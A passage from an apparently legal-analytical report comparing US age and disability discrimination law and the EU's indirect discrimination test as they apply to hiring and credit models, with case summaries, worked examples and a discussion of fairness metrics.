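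The rule also affects which inputs a developer should choose. The EEOC cites research that finds no relationship, or a slightly positive one, between age and job performance, and warns that managers' views of older workers often reflect stereotypes. It suggests replacing vague judgments with specific facts. For example, "technological skills" could become experience with a named piece of software, and "training potential" could become a record of training sought. At Knolls, the scores for flexibility and critical skills, where managers had the most discretion, had the strongest statistical links to the layoffs. A model trained on such scores would reproduce the managers' judgments and apply them more consistently.

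### Can job applicants bring age impact claims?

This may all be irrelevant to a hiring model if the ADEA does not let rejected applicants bring disparate impact claims. One provision of the Act forbids employers from refusing to hire someone because of age, and everyone agrees that it covers applicants who allege disparate treatment. Disparate impact claims depend on a neighbouring provision, which forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities or otherwise affect that person's "status as an employee". The words "any individual" support including applicants, but the references to employees weigh against it.

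The dispute matters because many common hiring criteria correlate with age but are distinct from it. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that firing someone for their years of service is not, in itself, disparate treatment based on age. The same reasoning makes it hard to challenge a limit on years of experience as intentional discrimination, so disparate impact may be an older applicant's only realistic claim.

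Two federal appeals courts have ruled against older job applicants. ABA Journal's *Older job applicants can't assert disparate impact in age-bias suits* describes R.J. Reynolds Tobacco's hiring guidelines for a "targeted candidate" two to three years out of college. Richard Villarreal applied at 49 and sued after the company rejected him. In 2016 the full Eleventh Circuit held that he could not bring a disparate impact claim because an applicant "has no 'status as an employee'", as quoted in Enjamio and Scavone's *11th Circ.'s Stance On Disparate Impact For Job Applicants* (2016). The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in June 2017, according to Jones Day's *R.J. Reynolds' victory in age discrimination case affirmed by Eleventh Circuit* (2017).

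The Seventh Circuit's *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp* (2019) reached the same conclusion. CareFusion had advertised for a lawyer with at least three but "no more than 7 years" of experience. It rejected Dale Kleber, who was 58 and had more experience than that, and hired a 29-year-old. The majority read "status as an employee" as limiting the whole provision to employees. It noted that the ADEA's parallel rule for labour unions expressly mentions applicants. It also relied on the fact that Congress added applicants to Title VII's version in 1972, a year after *Griggs*, but never to the ADEA's.

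Foley & Lardner's *Plain Language vs. Purpose* (2019) records a vote of eight to four. In a dissent reported by Courthouse News, Judge David Hamilton argued that nobody had offered a plausible policy reason for protecting current employees but not outsiders who apply for the same job. That criticism is strong because, under the majority's rule, the same experience filter could expose an employer to a claim from an internal candidate but not from an outside one. The majority answered that courts must apply the text Congress enacted, and its best evidence of what that text means is the 1972 amendment.

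Federal trial judges in northern California have sided with applicants. In *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017), the court relied on the words "any individual", and the firm later settled for nearly $12 million, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin reached the same result in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over software that screens job applicants. According to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*, Workday had argued that *Rabin* depended on deference to the EEOC, which the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright*. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin disagreed and found the agency's long-standing view persuasive in its own right. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately because an appeal would not materially speed up the end of the case, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias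 Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

An appeal court could still disagree with her. In *Smith*, Justice Scalia cast the fifth vote to allow age impact claims because he deferred to the EEOC, and he acknowledged in a footnote that the agency might be wrong to include applicants. For now, outside applicants have no federal age impact claim in the six states of the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, which include Florida and Illinois. Employers there have more reason under the ADEA to check the age effects of a promotion or layoff model than those of a hiring model, but a vendor that sells one hiring model nationwide cannot safely make that distinction.

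### Which ages should a developer compare?

A developer who does measure age disparities has to decide where to divide the groups. The obvious choice is 40, where the ADEA's protection begins, but that comparison can hide a large disparity among the oldest workers. For example, an employer might use a model to decide which of 300 employees to keep:

| Age | Employees | Kept | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
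| Under 40 | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| 40 to 49 | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| 50 and over | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| All 40 and over | 200 | 170 | 85% |

Employees over and under 40 keep their jobs at the same rate, so the impact ratio is 1. If the developer divides the workforce at 50 instead, the rate is 70% for the older group and 90% for the younger group, so the impact ratio is 0.77 and the gap is 4.4 standard deviations. Dividing at 40 hides this gap because the model's high retention rate for people in their forties offsets its low rate for people over 50.

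In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), the Third Circuit allowed claims based on the second kind of comparison. The company had laid off about 100 salaried employees, and some of those over 50 alleged that the process had disproportionately affected people their age. The court reasoned that the ADEA forbids discrimination based on an individual's age, not on membership in the class of people over 40. The Supreme Court had taken the same view of disparate treatment in *O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers* (1996), in which a company replaced a 56-year-old with a 40-year-old. The Third Circuit also drew on *Connecticut v. Teal*, where a favourable overall result for black employees did not excuse a test that had excluded some of them.

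The Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits had earlier refused such comparisons. In *Lowe v. Commack Union Free School District* (1989), the Second Circuit worried that an 85-year-old could claim a disparate impact on everyone aged 85 and over. The Eighth Circuit added in *EEOC v. McDonnell Douglas* (1999) that allowing these claims would require employers to achieve parity among an almost unlimited number of age groups. The Third Circuit has the better reading of the text, and significance testing partly addresses the practical objection, because a disparity among a handful of 85-year-olds will rarely be significant.

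A harder problem is that claimants can choose the dividing line after seeing the data. With five independent comparisons at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Overlapping age groups reduce that figure but do not remove the problem. In *Karlo*, the trial judge had excluded the workers' expert partly for failing to correct for multiple comparisons, and the Third Circuit told the judge to reconsider under a less demanding standard. The EEOC's regulation refers only to harm to people "within the protected age group" and does not specify which ages to compare. A developer can avoid the statistical problem by choosing the age bands before seeing any results, but testing only at 40 would miss a disparity that the Third Circuit recognises.

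### Disability law protects individuals

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) uses a justification standard that resembles Title VII's. It forbids selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, "an individual with a disability or a class of individuals with disabilities". An employer can defend a criterion by showing that it is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. The words "an individual" mean that a claimant does not need to show a difference between groups, and may have a claim even if everyone else with the same condition passed.

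The defence also requires the employer to show that the person could not do the job even with reasonable accommodation. The full Ninth Circuit applied this requirement in *Bates v. United Parcel Service* (2007). UPS had required delivery drivers to pass a federal hearing test even when their vans were too light for the federal rule to apply. The court held that the employer had to prove each part of the defence, and that a job-related standard must fairly and accurately measure the person's actual ability to perform the job's essential functions.

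A separate provision covers employment tests for people whose disability impairs their sensory, manual or speaking skills. The employer must choose and administer a test so that the results accurately reflect the aptitude it is supposed to measure, not the impairment, unless the impaired skill is the one the employer means to test. A typing test may therefore measure typing speed, but a knowledge test taken on a keyboard should not. The provision does not cover conditions such as depression, so applicants with those conditions would have to rely on the general rule about screening out.

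The employer must also make reasonable accommodation for the known limitations of a qualified applicant or employee, unless it can show undue hardship, which the ADA defines as significant difficulty or expense, judged partly by the employer's resources. For an automated assessment, an accommodation might be more time, a different format or an interview with a person. Neither Title VII's race provisions nor the ADEA contains a comparable duty to adjust a lawful test for an individual applicant.

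### A test that satisfies every group average

Suppose an insurer is hiring people to check claims. Its online test has 40 questions about a sample claim and a limit of 20 minutes, and applicants need 30 correct answers to pass. An anonymous survey shows these results:

| Applicants | Number | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disability | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| Any disability | 100 | 50 | 50% |
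| Disability affecting the hands or arms | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The pass rates match, even for the small group whose disabilities seem most likely to matter. One of the five people in that group who failed has a tremor, which makes her slow with a mouse. She answered 25 questions in the time allowed and got 24 right. With 30 minutes, at the same pace and accuracy, she would answer 37 and get about 35 right, comfortably above the pass mark.

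She had asked for the extra ten minutes when she booked the test, and the insurer refused. The job is mostly reading, and she could keep up by using dictation software. On these facts she has a strong claim under all three rules. The time limit screened her out because of her disability, the result reflected how well she could use her hands instead of her knowledge of claims, and the insurer turned down an accommodation that would have been almost no burden.

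Evidence about other applicants would not help the insurer much. Even if a validation study showed that people with higher scores usually do better work, her own score would still understate her ability. Checking the model for equal opportunity would not have revealed the problem either, because that standard allows a model to reject some capable people as long as it does so at the same rate in every group, and she would count as one of those errors. The insurer's position would be much stronger if the job required fast manual data entry and no accommodation would allow her to do it.

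The duty to accommodate covers only limitations that the employer knows about, so the applicant usually has to ask. An applicant who is told about a test's time limit can ask for more time, but someone with a stammer might not know that video interview software is scoring the rhythm of his speech, and so would have no reason to request a different format. Developers may therefore prevent more failures to accommodate by telling applicants what a tool measures than by adjusting the model's group averages.

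### The EEOC's withdrawn guidance

In May 2022, the EEOC issued guidance on how these ADA rules apply to software. One example was a chatbot that rejects anyone with a long gap in employment, which could screen out a person who had stopped work for medical treatment. Another was video software that infers problem-solving ability from speech patterns and underrates an applicant with a speech impediment. The agency warned employers that they could be responsible for a tool even if another company had designed it.

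The guidance also noted that when vendors advertise their products as "bias-free", they usually mean race or sex, and that equal average results do not show a product is free of disability bias, because each disability is unique. It advised employers to measure the necessary abilities directly rather than rely on characteristics that merely correlate with them. That advice is hard to reconcile with much of machine learning, which works by finding such correlations.

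The EEOC has since deleted its guidance on algorithms under Title VII and the ADA, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The agency had cited that guidance in support of Derek Mobley, who brought the Workday case. Chang dates the removal of the 2023 Title VII document to 27 January 2025, a week after the change of administration. The guidance was not binding, so its removal left the ADA's requirements unchanged.

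Applicants still need to explain how a tool disadvantaged them. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma because the complaint did not describe how Workday's products discriminated based on physical disability. HR Dive reports that the amended complaint points to employment gaps and patterns consistent with medical treatment. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubted that screening tools could reveal cancer or asthma. That doubt weakens a claim of intentional discrimination more than a screen-out claim, because a model that penalises employment gaps can exclude a cancer survivor without detecting the illness.

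### Is the federal test for race now looser than the one for age?

The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on Title VII created an odd contrast with the ADEA. In footnote 11, the Office of Legal Counsel noted that *Smith* had extended disparate impact to age, but declined to address age law because age is not a "suspect class". A suspect class is defined by a characteristic, such as race, that triggers the strictest constitutional review when a government uses it to classify people. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court applied only the rational-basis test to age and upheld a rule requiring state police officers to retire at 50.

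The footnote follows from the Office's main argument, which concerns pressure on employers to make decisions by race. If the ADEA leads an employer to monitor its workers' ages and keep more older workers, the constitutional objection is much weaker. The Office therefore did not need to reinterpret the ADEA to keep it constitutional.

As a result, the standards compare as follows:

| | Race: usual reading of Title VII | Race: Office of Legal Counsel | Age: *Smith*, *Meacham* and the EEOC regulation |
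|---|---|---|---|
| What the employer must show | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose | The factor is reasonable in both design and administration |
| Presumption for common requirements | None | They count as job related | None |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Claimant can win by proving one | Claimant can win only if it is clearly as effective and no more costly | No separate way for the claimant to win |
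| Measuring the disparity | Shows whether the employer needs validation | Draws race into employers' decisions | Helps to show that the employer acted reasonably |

The Office's test for race makes a practice easier to justify than the regulation's test for age does. If an aptitude test rejects more black applicants and more people over 40 than others, the employer starts a race case with a presumption in its favour under the Office's reading. In an age case brought by current employees, the employer would have to persuade a jury that it had designed the test sensibly and used it fairly. When the EEOC adopted the age regulation, it rejected a rational-basis standard because that standard "would afford no protection" against practices with a disparate impact on older workers. The same criticism applies to much of the Office's test for race.

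The Office also describes its standard as requiring a "reasonable" way of achieving a valid interest, so a court could read it as closer to the age standard than the rest of the opinion suggests. Unlike the ADEA, Title VII still lets claimants win by proving a less discriminatory alternative, though the Office would make that very difficult to prove.

This reversal gives good reason to doubt the Office's reading. In *Smith*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that disparate impact liability is narrower for age than under Title VII, partly because the ADEA excuses practices based on reasonable factors other than age. If business necessity already excused every rational practice, that clause would not have narrowed liability. The Office could reply that *Smith* did not consider the constitutional problem, but a court would still have to explain why Congress would protect older workers more than black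 workers from the same employment test.

Disability raises a similar difficulty. The opinion does not discuss the ADA, which also uses the phrase "consistent with business necessity." The Supreme Court declined to treat intellectual disability as a suspect classification in *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), so the constitutional argument for a lenient reading would not easily apply to disability. Employers could still use the Office's linguistic argument that "necessary" sometimes means only "useful." If courts accepted that argument only for Title VII, the same phrase would have different meanings in closely related statutes.

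Federal agencies are unlikely to enforce the stricter age standard vigorously, because President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate impact liability applies "in all contexts", including age. An older worker who wants a court to apply the reasonable factor test will therefore usually have to bring a private lawsuit.

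## What does the EU's indirect discrimination test ask?

To pass the EU's proportionality test, an employer or other company must prove that its practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Courts sometimes also weigh the harm against the aim, so a practice can fail even when nothing less harmful would work as well. In these respects, the test is harder to pass than most American readings of business necessity, although it accepts a wider range of aims. Companies may be unable to use this justification for some models, because using certain proxies may be direct discrimination, which they can rarely justify.

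### From *Bilka* to the directives

The test appears in several directives, which member states must write into their national law. Directive 2000/43 covers racial and ethnic origin, and Directive 2000/78 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation at work. Directive 2006/54 covers sex at work, and its definition, quoted in *Algorithmic discrimination* (Kelly-Lyth, 2025), matches the wording for race almost exactly. The directives set minimum standards, so national law can go further. National courts decide the cases and may ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret a directive. The Court often explains the test and leaves national courts to apply it, so courts in two countries could reach different conclusions about the same model.

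Tobler (2022), in *Indirect discrimination under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78*, traces the concept to the Court's early decisions on nationality and sex, and lists *Griggs* as one of its foreign precursors. The justification took its present form in *Bilka* (1986). Bilka, a German department store, gave part-time staff a company pension only if they had worked full time for at least 15 years out of 20. Karin Weber, who had moved to part-time work, did not qualify. The company said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays.

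The Court held that if the pension rule excluded far more women than men, Bilka had to show that the rule met a real business need and was appropriate and necessary for meeting it. The rule was an indirect way to staff a shop on Saturdays, and Bilka could have written Saturday shifts into its contracts instead. The directives later replaced "real need" with "legitimate aim", which sounds easier to satisfy.

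### The aim and the means

Courts accept most aims. Tobler lists cases in which the Court accepted the aims of preventing electricity fraud, reducing absence from work and presenting a neutral image to customers. But the aim must be unrelated to the protected characteristic, and saving money is not enough by itself. The Court applied the limit on saving money to a Polish hospital in *Szpital Kliniczny* (2021).

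The Court has also revived a requirement similar to the "real need" in *Bilka*. In *WABE* (2021), a German childcare company barred staff from wearing visible religious, political or philosophical signs around parents and children. The Court accepted neutrality as an aim but required the company to prove a genuine need for it, for example by showing what parents wanted or what harm the business would otherwise suffer.

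The limit on saving money raises a difficulty for commercial models. In *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2026) applies the test to the Princeton Review, an American tutoring company that charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same course depending on the customer's postcode. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price. He expects a judge would accept profit as a legitimate aim, and the result would then depend on the product and the size of the price difference. A 25% difference on groceries would be harder to defend than a 1% difference on caviar. He may be right about profit, but a company would have a stronger case if it named the specific need its model serves, such as "finding people who can do this job" for a hiring model, rather than "cutting the cost of recruitment".

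The means are appropriate if they help to achieve the aim and the company pursues that aim consistently. In *Kücükdeveci* (2010), a German law ignored any work done before the age of 25 when calculating an employee's notice period. The government wanted to make it easier to dismiss young workers, who can more easily change jobs. But the rule also shortened the notice periods of older workers who had joined their employer before 25, so the Court found it inappropriate.

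Consistency could be a problem in the licence example, because the model still passes 10% of applicants without a licence. An employer that says the job requires one will have to explain why these applicants pass.

A practice is not necessary if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the aim, and the alternative can leave the rule in place. In *Achbita* (2017), a Belgian company dismissed a receptionist who wanted to wear an Islamic headscarf. The Court said that the national court had to check whether the company could have offered her a post without customer contact, without taking on an additional burden. An employer that uses a screening model might have to consider having a person review some rejections, even if no better model exists.

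### How the test worked in *CHEZ*

In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied every part of the test to one set of facts. Anelia Nikolova ran a grocery shop in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. In 1999 and 2000, the electricity company had put all the district's meters on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, while its meters in other districts were at 1.70 metres. Nikolova thought the company was overcharging her, but she could not read her meter to check. She told the Court that she was not Roma, but it held that she could still bring a claim because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

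The company said it was preventing tampering and illegal connections. The Court accepted this aim but required the company to prove how much tampering had taken place and why there was still a major risk some 25 years after the practice began. Calling the problem "common knowledge", as the company apparently had, was not enough.

The Court thought high meters were appropriate because they probably did make tampering harder. On necessity, Bulgaria's equality commission had pointed out that other electricity companies had returned their meters to a normal height and used different techniques against tampering. If the national court found that such techniques would work, placing meters high was unnecessary and therefore unlawful.

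The Court then added a step that is not explicit in the directive. Even if no other measure was as effective, the national court had to decide whether the disadvantages were disproportionate to the aims. The practice was offensive and stigmatising, and it kept people from monitoring their electricity use. It also applied to everyone in the district, although most had probably done nothing wrong. The Court left the decision to the national court but wrote that the practice seemed impossible to justify. Tobler notes that the Court rarely takes this last step.

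This reasoning creates a problem for predictive models. A fraud model that raises the risk score of everyone in a postcode also burdens many honest people because of what their neighbours have done. A company using such a model could answer that it also uses many other facts about each person and that a higher score leads only to a quick identity check. Both points would help under *CHEZ*, where the electricity company had treated the whole district alike for decades.

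### How large must the disadvantage be?

In *CHEZ*, the Court also held that a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious or obvious. The practice need only disadvantage people of a given ethnic origin in particular, and the Court found that it did because it was likely to affect Roma people "in considerably greater proportions". The Bulgarian court had no statistics on how many Roma lived in the district, but it was enough that the company mounted meters high up only in districts known to be mainly Roma.

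The leading case on statistics is *Seymour-Smith* (1999), which concerned Britain's rule that employees needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. The Court said statistics can show a disparity if a considerably smaller percentage of women than men can meet the requirement, or if a smaller gap is persistent and relatively constant over a long period. It doubted that the 1985 figures, with an impact ratio of 0.89, met the first standard. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but held that the government had justified the rule.

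The 1985 disparity looks larger if one counts the people the rule excluded, who were 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women. By that measure, women were 38% more likely to lose protection. In *YS v NK* (2020), the Court said the best approach is to compare the proportions of men and women whom a rule does and does not affect. It did not say how large the difference must be. Conditional demographic disparity is one attempt to standardise the statistics.

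Claimants can also win without statistics. The directives cover a practice that "would" disadvantage a group, so a likely effect is enough, and judges may rely on common sense or on an explanation of how the disadvantage arises. For example, a rule that employees must be clean-shaven clearly disadvantages Sikh men. Tobler recommends that national courts use this easier approach where possible, partly because data on ethnicity and sexual orientation are often unavailable. She cites a warning that such arguments can reinforce stereotypes. They also work less well against a model with hundreds of inputs, because the model's effects are hard to guess.

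A statistical gap does not always lead to a finding of discrimination. In *Horgan and Keegan* (2019), Ireland had lowered the pay of teachers who joined from 2011 onward. About 70% of the new teachers that year were 25 or under, so the cut mainly affected young people. The Court nevertheless found no age discrimination, because the lower pay depended on the date of recruitment, and teachers who joined before 2011 had been the same age on average when they were recruited.

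### Who has to prove what?

The claimant must present facts that suggest discrimination before the burden of proof shifts to the defendant, and someone who sees only a rejection may find it very hard to get those facts. In *Meister* (2012), a 45-year-old Russian-born woman applied twice for the same job at a German company. The company did not dispute that she was qualified, but it never interviewed her and refused to tell her anything about the person it hired.

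The Court held that she had no right to this information. It added that a national court could count the refusal to disclose it among the facts that suggest discrimination, since otherwise a defendant could defeat the law by withholding information. Germany's Federal Labour Court nevertheless rejected her claim in 2013. In *CHEZ*, the Court repeated the principle and told the Bulgarian court that it could also consider the company's failure to produce evidence of tampering.

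*Danfoss* (1989) is an older case but a better precedent for claims about opaque models. A Danish employer added individual supplements to basic pay, and its employees could not tell how it calculated them. Men earned nearly 7% more than women on average. The Court held that when a pay system lacks all transparency, and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The same reasoning could apply to an employer that cannot explain a model's scores, although the claimant would still need figures for the two groups.

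Data protection law may provide some of the missing information. Kelly-Lyth points to the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit assessment company had used her data to assess her. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides what to pass on. But an explanation of one person's score does not show how the model treats groups, and Zuiderveen Borgesius still lists hidden discrimination among the law's weaknesses.

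Outsiders can sometimes measure a disparity themselves. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook and recorded who saw them. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body whose rulings are not binding, found that Facebook's system discriminated by sex because it showed advertisements for stereotypically female jobs mainly to women. The institute said that Meta, which owns Facebook, should have monitored and adjusted the system. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights concluded that the system discriminated indirectly. Outsiders can test few hiring models this way, because they would have to submit large numbers of realistic applications.

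### How does it compare with business necessity?

Kelly-Lyth presents objective justification and business necessity as counterparts, but they differ at almost every step:

| | US: business necessity | EU: objective justification |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Claimant must prove it, normally with statistics | Claimant must establish facts that suggest it, and EU law does not require statistics |
| Aim | Must relate to the job in question | Any genuine aim unrelated to the protected characteristic |
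| Necessity | Courts disagree, and some require only job relatedness | No measure with a smaller disparate effect would achieve the aim |
| Alternatives | Claimant must prove one | Defendant must show that none would do |
| Balancing | No separate step | Court may weigh the harm against the aim |

Who has the burden of proof on alternatives may matter most when the disputed practice is a model, because an American claimant can rarely build a better model without the training data. In the EU, the burden of defending the choice falls on the company, which can train and compare other models. In practice, someone still has to suggest a plausible alternative, as the equality commission did in *CHEZ*, because a company can hardly disprove every possibility.

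European law is more lenient about aims. *WABE* was about a company's image, which has little to do with how well someone looks after children. Critics of the headscarf cases argue that the Court gave employers' interests too much weight. The Court is also more lenient with governments than the test's wording suggests. When a member state defends a social policy, the Court sometimes asks only whether the measure is "manifestly inappropriate".

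The directives also contain no validation rules like those in the Uniform Guidelines. A company can choose what kind of evidence to offer, but no accepted method can reassure it before a lawsuit.

### Which characteristics get the most protection?

| Characteristic | Areas that the directives cover | Justifying direct discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Work, education, social protection, goods and services, housing | Narrow exceptions |
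| Sex | Work, social security, goods and services | Narrow exceptions at work, somewhat wider for goods and services |
| Age | Work | National law may allow it if it is proportionate |
| Disability | Work | Narrow exceptions |

The directives therefore apply to a lender's model if it disadvantages women or an ethnic minority, but not if it disadvantages older or disabled people. National law may cover those groups. The European Commission proposed a wider directive in 2008, but member states had not adopted it when Tobler wrote her report.

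Protection against race discrimination covers the most areas, but the Court has read it narrowly in one respect. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish citizen born in Bosnia complained that a Danish lender required extra proof of identity from people born outside the EU and the neighbouring free-trade countries. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, because country of birth does not determine ethnic origin and the rule did not single out a particular ethnic group. A credit model that gives lower scores to everyone born outside those countries might escape the race directive for the same reason. One critic cited by Tobler objects that xenophobia is often directed at foreigners in general.

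Age is the only characteristic in Directive 2000/78 for which national law may permit direct discrimination under a general proportionality test. The discrimination must serve a social policy aim, such as one concerning employment or training. In *Age Concern England* (2009), the Court distinguished such aims from an employer's individual reasons, such as cutting costs or becoming more competitive, and required a high standard of proof. An employer that enters applicants' ages into a model to improve its predictions would probably be acting for an individual reason, not a social policy aim.

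An American employer, by contrast, cannot use the reasonable factor defence for a rule that openly uses age. But when a neutral rule disadvantages older workers, that defence is easier to meet than the EU test, because a European employer must show that the rule was necessary. EU law also protects younger workers, so a requirement of 20 years' experience could be indirect age discrimination.

Employers must provide reasonable accommodation for disabled workers unless the burden would be disproportionate. In *HR Rail* (2022), the Court held that this can include moving someone to a different job. The duty also affects the test for indirect discrimination. In *DW v Nobel Plastiques* (2019), a Spanish manufacturer selected workers for dismissal based on low productivity, a limited range of skills and frequent absence. These criteria put a disabled worker at a disadvantage, and the Court held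 that her dismissal would be indirect discrimination unless the employer had first provided reasonable accommodation. An employer that uses similar data to score its staff would need to check whether each disabled worker had reasonable accommodation when it collected the data.

### Can a proxy be direct discrimination?

If a model discriminates directly rather than indirectly, the law usually doesn't let the company justify it. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court ruled against insurance premiums based on sex, even though sex helps to predict claims. American lawyers mostly assume that a developer can avoid disparate treatment by leaving protected characteristics out of a model, provided nobody chose the other inputs in order to discriminate. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, argue that this is not enough in Europe, because direct discrimination requires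 no intent and can arise from a proxy.

They propose two conditions, proxy capacity and proxy use. Proxy capacity means that the model contains a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. Proxy use means that this criterion significantly influenced the model's output and led it to treat someone less favourably. Besides pregnancy, marriage is such a criterion in a country where same-sex couples cannot marry, so a credit model that rewards marriage there would discriminate directly by sexual orientation.

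Courts have no settled test for how closely a criterion must be linked to a protected characteristic to count as direct discrimination. British judges ask whether everyone the criterion disadvantages has the characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men aged 60 to 64 paid because of the difference, so this was direct discrimination. The Court of Justice goes further and can find direct discrimination even when the criterion also disadvantages people without the characteristic. In *WABE* and a joined case, it held that a ban on all visible signs of belief was not direct discrimination if the employer applied it equally. It also held that a ban on only large signs could be, because some religions require large head coverings. Such a ban would also affect people wearing large political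 badges.

Weerts and colleagues suggest asking whether the criterion would apply to the person but for the protected characteristic. They illustrate the search for proxies with a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They use mutual information to measure how much one variable reveals about another, scaled from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). A person's relationship to the householder scores only 0.271 as a proxy for sex. But two of its categories, "husband" and "wife", reveal sex almost perfectly, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would miss a clear proxy.

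Proxies can also combine several inputs. For example, if a school admitted only boys until a certain year, its former students over a certain age may all be men, even though attendance alone is weak evidence of someone's sex. A model could find such combinations without anyone noticing.

The argument has limits, some of which Weerts and colleagues acknowledge. Most correlations are too weak to count. All 23 people from Laos in the census data belong to the same racial category, but after *Jyske Finans* a court would probably not treat country of origin as inextricably linked to race. Using postcodes or career breaks would also normally be assessed as indirect discrimination. Some philosophers also doubt that we can meaningfully imagine the same person with a different race or sex, since these characteristics shape so much of a life.

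A defendant could also argue that the court should look at the whole model. Tobler reads the cases as usually treating discrimination as indirect when both the people who benefit and those who lose out are mixed groups, and almost any hiring model accepts and rejects both men and women. The reply is that courts have always examined the criterion. If a model deducts points for attending a women's college, as Amazon's experimental tool reportedly did, everyone who loses those points is a woman, whoever else the model rejects. This reply is convincing for a single input with a visible penalty, but much weaker for a combination of hundreds of inputs, where a court might struggle to identify any criterion.

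If courts treated every input that helps to reveal sex or ethnicity as direct discrimination, companies could justify almost nothing. The requirement of proxy use partly addresses this concern. Photographs may contain enough information to predict skin colour, but a model trained on them discriminates directly only if it uses that information to someone's disadvantage.

Under *CHEZ*, direct discrimination can also depend on why the company chose the criterion. The Court said the high meters would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept them for reasons relating to the residents' Roma origin. A developer who selects postcodes because they correlate with ethnicity would fall under this rule even if the correlation were far from perfect. When an algorithm selects the inputs, there may be no human reason for the choice, and Weerts and colleagues think the existing cases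 on human motives provide no clear test for machines.

Equal selection rates would not make direct discrimination lawful. A woman who lost points for attending a women's college could still have a claim even if the developer had adjusted the results so that men and women passed at the same rate. To find this kind of discrimination, a developer has to examine how the model uses each input.

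## Does any legal test correspond to a fairness metric?

No metric corresponds to a whole legal test, because each test has several steps and a metric can match at most one of them. The impact ratio resembles the first step, where the claimant shows a disparity. Conditional demographic disparity, which compares people who are alike on chosen factors, resembles the disparity that remains after the defendant has justified those factors. Much of the disagreement is about which factors a developer may hold constant. In the licence example, the hiring model has an impact ratio of 0.75 overall but no disparity once the developer holds licence status constant.

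### What each metric holds constant

The main proposals lead to different conclusions about that model. To compare them, suppose the employer could find out how every applicant would perform. Of the applicants who passed, 80% would do the job well, compared with 30% of those the model rejected. These proportions are the same in both groups, with or without a licence.

| | Comparison group | Protected group |
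|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, all applicants | 40% | 30% |
| Pass rate, licence holders | 60% | 60% |
| Pass rate, applicants without a licence | 10% | 10% |
| Pass rate, people who would do the job well | 64% | 53% |
| Proportion of those passed who would do the job well | 80% | 80% |

The model fails demographic parity and equal opportunity but satisfies conditional demographic parity and predictive parity. The equal opportunity gap also disappears once the licence is held constant. Among people who would do the job well, the model passes 80% of those with a licence and 23% of those without one, regardless of group. The result here therefore depends more on which factor is held constant than on which metric is used.

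Demographic parity compares groups without holding anything constant, conditional demographic parity holds a chosen factor constant, such as having a licence, and equalized odds holds the recorded outcome constant. A justification standard also determines which differences between people may explain a difference in results. The legal and technical questions therefore overlap, but less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, argue that machine learning researchers often misunderstand the US legal concepts they borrow. For example, Weerts and colleagues note that some researchers use "disparate impact" to mean demographic parity. In a US court, unequal selection rates are only the first step in a disparate impact case, and an employer that fails demographic parity can still win.

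### Conditional demographic disparity as evidence

Wachter and colleagues recommend conditional demographic disparity for European cases partly because it needs only the decisions, the groups and a set of factors chosen by the courts, not knowledge of how rejected people would have performed. They would report the size of the gap instead of a pass or fail, so that judges could weigh it against the harm and the justification. Checking every combination of factors would produce false alarms, as checking every age band would, so they advise averaging across subgroups and testing a single subgroup only if there was good reason to suspect a problem before anyone looked at the data.

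In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell later connected conditional demographic parity to the defendant's justification. They argue that if a court accepts the justification, the system as a whole should satisfy this metric, meaning that the justified factor should account for the entire difference between the groups. This is the most direct translation of a justification standard into a fairness constraint yet proposed, but developers can apply it only after someone has decided what is justified.

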